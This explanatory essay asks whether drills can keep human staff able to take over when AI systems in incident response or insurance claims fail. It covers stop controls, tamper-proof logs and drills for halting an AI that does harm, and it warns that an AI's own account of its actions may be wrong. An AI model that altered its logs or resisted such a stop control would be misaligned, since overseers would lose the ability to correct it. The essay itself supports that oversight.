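AI might give responders more practice for a while. It lets companies write and change software faster, and more changes can cause more failures. Reed said that AI's main effect on his work so far had been more incidents. Engineers will run short of practice only if AI also resolves most of the failures, and neither Reed nor InfoQ gives figures on how often it does.

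Some of those making the argument would profit if people accepted it. Uptime Labs sells incident-response training based on simulated outages, and Rootly sells software for managing incidents. The discussion took place at an Uptime Labs event, and participants' recommendations included simulations and regular practice. Reed coordinates incidents for a living and isn't selling a product, but also sees AI mostly when something has gone wrong. They may still be right, but this is a reason to want measurements, such as how long engineers take to diagnose a fault unaided before their company adopts AI agents and a year afterwards.

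### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Some lost skills don't matter. Reed mentions assembly language, the low-level instructions that programmers once wrote by hand. Compilers now produce assembly automatically. Few programmers could write it themselves, but companies don't run drills to prepare for a compiler failure.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, describe a similar change as "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts AI to spot growths might spend less effort on searching each image and more on making sure that the camera has seen the whole bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when AI is absent or misleading. The Polish study measured only how often doctors found adenomas, so it can't show whether they had become better at anything else.

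The comparison with compilers is weaker when AI makes mistakes that are hard to notice, because engineers have to check an AI's diagnosis, while programmers rarely have to check a compiler's work. It also matters whether the work can wait. A clinic could postpone routine colonoscopies if its software failed and its doctors no longer trusted themselves to work without it, but a company can't put off fixing an outage.

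AI can also spread expert knowledge. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems on average. Less experienced workers tended to benefit most, as they did in several other studies. But the benefit may last only while workers have the AI. Shen and Tamkin also cite research on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

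Better-designed AI tools may let people keep more of what they gain. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who practised mathematics with ChatGPT-written hints improved significantly, while those without help barely improved. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor made its students work through the reasoning themselves.

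These tools succeeded in settings designed for learning. Employees usually need to finish a task, and an assistant that withholds the answer would annoy someone with a deadline. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could, as many employers do, and 12 of the 25 AI users whose recordings they analysed fell into the low-scoring groups. Several AI companies offer a learning mode, but employees have little reason to turn it on if their employer rewards only speed.

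## Could drills make up for the practice that AI takes away?

If staff get little practice because AI does their ordinary work, their employer can schedule drills. How much the drills help depends on how many real incidents staff still handle, how quickly they forget, and how many staff the employer has kept. Three calculations with invented figures illustrate these limits.

### Three illustrative calculations

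Suppose 12 engineers share 240 incidents a year, so each handles 20, or about one every two and a half weeks. Their company then introduces an AI agent that resolves 95% of incidents by itself:

240 × 0.05 = 12 incidents left, or 1 per engineer

A drill every three months would add four chances to practice a year, for a total of five. The engineers would get five times as much practice as without drills, but only a quarter of what they had before.

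If the 12 remaining incidents reach the engineers at random, about a third of the team will go a year without a real one. Bainbridge's argument implies that these incidents will also tend to be the hard ones.

The company could hold more drills. *Introducing Rootly Academy* (Kalache, 2026) describes simulated incidents that last 15 to 30 minutes, followed by a debrief of up to ten minutes. Nineteen of these, enough to replace every lost incident, would take each engineer less than 13 hours a year. Most companies could spare that time, but half an hour in a simulation may teach much less than a real outage that lasts all afternoon.

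Whether five practice sessions are enough depends on how quickly skill fades. A simple model assumes that people lose the same fraction of their remaining skill every month:

S(t) = S0 · exp(−t/τ)

Here S0 is the level of skill just after a drill and t is the number of months since then. The constant τ (tau) sets the speed of the decline, because after τ months people have 37% of their starting skill left. If Smin is the lowest acceptable level, the longest safe interval between drills is:

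t = τ · ln(S0 / Smin)

Suppose engineers diagnose 95% of test faults correctly just after a drill, and the company needs at least 70%. The natural logarithm of 0.95/0.70 is about 0.305, so the safe interval between drills is 3.7 months if τ is 12 months, and 11 months if τ is 36. Quarterly drills would be enough in both cases, but the margin is narrow in the first.

Nobody appears to have measured τ for engineers who respond to incidents. The curve may also have a different shape, since Tatel and Ackerman found that physical skills fade at a roughly steady rate. If the company needed 80% instead of 70%, the 3.7 months would shrink to 2.1. A team that rotates three kinds of drill, one per quarter, repeats each kind only every nine months. With τ at 12 months, a skill exercised by only one kind of drill would fall from 95% to 45% in that time.

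The third calculation concerns capacity. Suppose AI settles 10,000 insurance claims a day, and the insurer has kept 20 people who can each settle 40:

20 × 40 = 800 claims, or 8% of the daily total

The other 9,200 have to wait. Working faster would help little, since even 50 claims per person would raise the total only to 10%. The drill must therefore rehearse triage, or deciding which claims cannot wait. Reading every claim to decide would take too long, because at one minute each, 10,000 claims would take 167 hours, and 20 people work only 160 hours in total in an eight-hour day. The insurer needs a way to sort claims that relies on neither the AI nor a person reading each one, such as a simple filter for customers who cannot live in their homes.

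A three-day outage would leave 27,600 unsettled claims. If the AI could settle 12,000 a day once it came back, it would need two weeks to clear the backlog alongside its normal work, so staff would have to keep setting priorities for those two weeks.

### Three drills for an AI-run function

An AI system may stop working, keep working but make mistakes, or do something so harmful that people have to stop it. The table shows what the insurer's staff would need in each case and how organizers could judge the drill.

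| | The AI is unavailable | The AI is working but wrong | People must stop the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Open claims and documents that staff can read without the AI | Original documents, and test claims with known answers | A full log of the AI's actions, which the AI cannot alter |
| Access | Logins that work during the outage | The evidence behind each decision | A stop control outside the AI system, and accounts that can reverse payments |
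| Authority | Someone on duty who can start the fallback and postpone claims | Staff who may overrule the AI and hold payments | Someone on duty who can stop the AI without asking a manager |
| Current instructions | Triage rules and a manual procedure that matches today's systems | How to check a decision and whom to warn | What to stop, how to undo its effects and when to restart |
| A pass | Staff settle urgent claims on time and can account for all the others | Staff notice the error without a hint, find every affected claim and leave correct decisions alone | All actions stop within a set time, and the staff's list of past actions matches the organizers' |

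When the AI is unavailable, engineers still need access to the systems they have to repair, which is easy to overlook. Pan (2026), in *The LLM Provider Incident Runbook*, describes a December 2024 outage that took down OpenAI's services for more than four hours. A new monitoring service had overwhelmed the system that controls the company's servers. Recovery took so long partly because engineers lacked "break-glass tooling", emergency tools for when normal procedures stop working.

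More ordinary obstacles can also cause delay. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, has published a procedure called *AI Gateway* for switching to another AI provider in two to five minutes instead of 30 to 60. Engineers need access to GitLab's store of secret settings, and anyone without it must file a request with the IT department. They must also restart the latest version of the software, because an older one could undo security fixes. A drill would show who lacks access and whether people choose the right version when they are in a hurry.

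When the AI is working but wrong, there may be no alarm. daily.dev, summarizing a news report, describes a talk by Alex Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer who has used the company's Claude model to respond to incidents. Claude once mistook a broken cache (a store of earlier results kept for reuse) for a shortage of capacity. An engineer who accepted that diagnosis might add more servers and leave the fault in place. One example can't show how often current models make this mistake, but it is a good basis for a drill. Organizers could give staff a series of AI diagnoses, most of them correct, and see whether anyone checks the plausible wrong one. The series needs correct diagnoses because otherwise a team could pass by rejecting everything.

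The drill also tests whether the routine for checking the AI's work is adequate. If the AI wrongly settled 2% of the insurer's claims, it would make 200 mistakes a day. An employee who checked 50 random claims would have a 64% chance of coming across at least one, and might take it for an isolated error. More practice would not make up for checking too few claims.

People need a control that can stop an AI system whatever it is doing. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google's site reliability engineers use AI agents to repair services. A "Red Button" lets the engineers pause all the agents' current actions, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. Each agent has its own identity, separate from any person's, and Google keeps a permanent record of what the agent does.

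An exercise could test whether such a control stops everything the agent has started. A payment that has already gone to the bank, for example, will not stop when the agent does. The exercise should also include running the fallback, since an insurer drops to 8% of its normal capacity as soon as it stops its AI. Whoever is on duty knows this and may hesitate to stop it.

Reconstructing what the AI did takes different skills from stopping it. Staff should work mainly from the record of actions, because the AI's own explanation may be wrong. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that inserts faults into the work of AI agents and marks each one in a step-by-step record. Organizers could hide those marks from the team and later compare them with the team's account to score the drill objectively.

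### What organizations had tried by late 2026

No organization appears to have published a test of whether drills help people recover from an AI failure. Companies have tried several related exercises, but most accounts come from firms that sell something connected with the exercises.

In March 2026, the vendors Rootly and Uptime Labs launched a joint training programme. Participants work on an outage, alone or as a team, while dealing with customers, managers and colleagues played by AI. Experienced incident commanders then review the drill with them. Participants can earn one certificate for handling an incident and another for commanding the response. They have to show their competence in drills rather than in a multiple-choice test.

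The format makes frequent practice easy, and the AI characters create some of the interruptions of a real outage. But the programme concentrates on communication, coordination and deciding with incomplete information. Kalache does not mention drills in which the responders' own AI tools fail or mislead them, and gives no figures on whether graduates handle real incidents better.

In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, an article for the incident-software company PagerDuty, Bird (2026) writes that software engineers have nothing as good as a flight simulator. Real incidents don't repeat neatly, and an AI agent can fail in new ways every time its maker upgrades it. PagerDuty wants to build exercises from customers' past incidents. The faults should be realistic, but if people resolved the original incident without AI, organizers would have to add what happens when an AI agent has already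 spent 20 minutes on the wrong repair.

Other companies have tried periods without AI, which resemble hand flying on ordinary flights. Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* reports a trial in which about 120 people used AI as much as possible for one day and avoided it for another. On the second day, more than 80% felt an urge to ask AI, and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% said they were more confident about when not to use it.

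Atlassian sells AI tools, but it also reports that nearly half of the reflections from the first day mentioned the effort of checking and correcting AI's work. The trial shows how quickly the habit forms, but nobody tested whether people had lost or regained any skill, and one day is probably too short for either. Atlassian suggests repeating the exercise monthly or quarterly, which would let an employer score the same kind of task each time.

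The website No AI Fridays recommends spending one day a week without AI assistants to prevent skill loss. Its author, who signs as chief executive of the programming project htmx, claims to have made the practice compulsory there. The site is partly a joke and reports no results. It sensibly suggests that programmers can still let AI review code they wrote themselves, since they may learn from the criticism.

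Lubnina (2026) reports in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*) that partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend days without AI, which they compare to school tests without a calculator. In an internal survey, almost 90% of managers blamed declining skills on blind trust in AI's answers. The file-storage company Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles. A day without AI at least gives people practice at their own jobs. Puzzles seem much less likely to help someone restore a database, given how much even experienced pilots struggle when a familiar emergency takes an unfamiliar form.

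Companies have also rehearsed the loss of an AI provider. *We made our LLM gateway a single point of failure*, a first-hand account from the software company Buildkite, describes a gateway that connected about 40 internal services to their AI models. Engineers had added it so that requests could move to another provider when one failed. During a game day, they found that a failure of the gateway itself would take everything down. The author's posts promote one gateway product, so the comparison with its competitors is unreliable, but the admission that the safeguard created a new weakness is more believable.

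Tetrate, which sells software for routing requests between AI providers, recommends such a drill every quarter. It advises customers to force errors from one provider in a test environment, time the switch to another, and then check the logs and the second provider's behaviour. Tetrate doesn't count a switch as failover if somebody has to change a setting by hand. GitLab's procedure would not meet that standard, but it keeps a few engineers familiar with how the switch works.

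Researchers have made the most progress in testing the AI agents themselves. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) calls itself the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate agents based on language models, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists several other fault-injection tools for such agents.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative experiment for people who design drills. It tested how agents cope when the outside tools they rely on, such as databases and calculators, fail. To choose realistic faults, the researchers collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects and classified the failures people had reported. About 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or unusable answers without an error message, and 10% were delays or missing replies. The researchers then gave two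 AI models 25 tasks, both without faults and with faults in those proportions. They used three software frameworks and repeated each combination three times.

Faults cut the agents' average score for completing the task, as judged by another AI model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet the agents still finished more than 90% of their runs. A company that tracked only whether runs finished would have seen little sign of this drop, which is a good reason not to limit drills to outages.

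The larger model had six times as many parameters but kept no larger a share of its normal score. Both models came from OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss family and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may cope better. The mix of faults was also deliberately harsh, with 91% of them permanent, because people report lasting failures more often than brief ones.

Like Netflix's experiments, tests that inject faults into AI agents train the systems' designers more than the people who would take over. An organization could get more from these tests by showing its staff the agents' answers without saying which runs had faults. Staff would learn what a failing agent's work looks like, and the organization would find out whether they can recognize it.

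The best measurements of incident response come from Google and cover engineers who have AI to help them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that an AI-written hypothesis about the cause shortened the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Screens that automatically gather the relevant evidence shortened it by about 44% for the incidents they cover. Neither figure measures how well the same engineers would do without this help. Google says it has enough incidents to compare different ways of working in controlled trials, so it could also test whether engineers who drill regularly do better than others when the AI is switched off.

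### Experience that drills cannot supply

Experienced engineers know many things about a system that they could not write down, and critics doubt that a few drills can replace the years it took to learn them. Great Circle (2026) gives the example of an engineer who notices something odd during an incident because they were troubleshooting the same service the week before. If AI had done that earlier work, the clue would mean nothing to them. In the essay *Agentic Skill Decay*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) attributes most of their own judgement to "thousands of small reps", such as debugging failures and living with designs that had looked good at first.

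These are opinions, but they fit the evidence that people learn less when AI solves the problem for them. The first calculation also supports them, since five sessions a year cannot match 20 incidents, let alone thousands of small tasks. In ordinary work, people also keep encountering things that nobody thought to put in a drill. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a speaker said that engineers who are on call for only a few days each quarter get "rusty". Even those engineers spend more time with a live system than someone who attends one short drill.

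Drills alone can't answer this objection, so people need to keep some of the real work. In the first example, the AI agent resolves 228 incidents a year. If the company gave a random tenth of them to people, each engineer would handle about two more real incidents a year, bringing the total to seven sessions, including drills. Customers would wait longer for some repairs, so the company should choose incidents that do little harm. It would have to include easy ones, which newcomers need most.

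Engineers could also write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which would take less time than a drill. Osmani similarly advises beginners to form a hypothesis before they ask for help and to try to predict what might fail. This could provide a few minutes of practice in many of the 228 incidents without slowing the repair. Because the engineers would not have to act on their diagnoses, they would practise judgement more than restoring a service. Nobody has yet tested whether this method preserves either skill.

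### When the manual process no longer exists

Some companies may have nothing left to practise because they have closed the old software, let the paper forms go out of date and moved the staff to other jobs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google go further and call it "counterproductive" to try to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills" once AI handles routine repairs. They want engineers to design the limits on what AI can do, check the data used to evaluate it and govern its behaviour.

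Some old skills are no longer useful and may even be dangerous. A traditional way to end an outage is to return to the last version of the software that worked. But when AI agents make dozens of changes in quick succession, going back could also remove urgent security fixes made since then. Google's engineers therefore recommend switching off only the faulty feature or having AI write a targeted repair. A drill that taught people to restore the old version would train them for the way systems used to work.

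But Google's design still depends on people who can diagnose a fault. Its main repair agent acts alone only in minor incidents. It needs a person's approval for critical ones, and hands over to a person when it can't find the cause. Approving a repair takes much of the same knowledge as choosing one. Google also grades its agents against incidents that human experts have checked, and the agents learn from records of how people responded. If people respond to fewer incidents, Google will have fewer of those records, and its experts may become less able to check them.

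An organization needs to preserve the result that matters, and it may not need the old process to do so. During an outage, an insurer without a manual claims department could pay a fixed advance to customers in urgent need and extend the deadlines for everyone else. Its staff would need to practise identifying those customers, and its lawyers would have to approve the rules in advance. Other functions can stop for a while, and the drill need only show that they stop safely.

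Bird suggests that teams ask "What can you fly manually?" and make an honest list. If an essential function can neither stop nor continue in a reduced form, training will not fix the problem. The organization would first have to build a fallback, perhaps a simpler rule-based program, and then have people practice running it.

### Would a second AI be a better fallback?

A second AI can handle far more work than people can. The insurer's 20 employees could handle 8% of the claims, while another AI system might handle them all. Assembled's *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to* reports that automatic switching between AI providers cut the delay from more than five minutes to a fraction of a second. The company, which sells AI tools for customer support, says it achieved 99.97% uptime, or less than three hours of failure a year, and that nobody had to step in during several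 provider outages. These are the vendor's own figures, but the claim is credible because the mechanism is simple.

A backup helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the main system. Suppose each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the failures affect both, that rises to more than four hours.

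On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services had overlapping outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error cut off some users of OpenAI's ChatGPT from 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time. Anthropic's Claude had an infrastructure fault that ended by 9:16. Some services of SpaceXAI's Grok were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologized to the "compute partners" it had affected.

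Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once. The companies have not identified a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether it was a coincidence or a shared dependency that outsiders can't see. Either way, a company that used one of these services as a backup for another could have lost both for part of the morning. Customers who don't know which data centres their providers share cannot calculate this risk in advance.

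Some backups rely on the same developer's models as the main service. GitLab's example moves requests from a Claude model hosted by Google to the same model hosted by Amazon. This works well if Google's service fails, but if the model gives a wrong answer, the backup will probably give the same one. Salesforce has built automatic switching between OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, which offers OpenAI's models, and planned to add other companies' models later.

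Even two models from different companies will both go wrong if they read the same corrupted record, follow the same outdated instructions or use the same broken tool. In Iannillo's experiment the faults were in the tools, so replacing the model would not have removed them. Models from different companies might also make similar mistakes because they learned from similar material. When AI writes software, Google tries to reduce this kind of risk by strictly separating the agent that writes the code from the one that tests or reviews it.

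A second AI is therefore a good fallback when the first is unavailable, as long as the two don't share a provider or gateway. It is less dependable when the first is working but wrong. It could still help as a second opinion, because staff can investigate where the two models disagree, but agreement proves little if both had the same evidence. After stopping an AI system for doing harm, people should find out why it did so before giving another one the same permissions.

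A reliable backup also takes away practice. Assembled's engineers no longer have to do anything when a provider fails, so they may be slow to act when the automatic switch to another provider breaks. Companies that rely on a second AI should therefore turn off both systems in at least some drills, and have people decide which one to trust when the two disagree.
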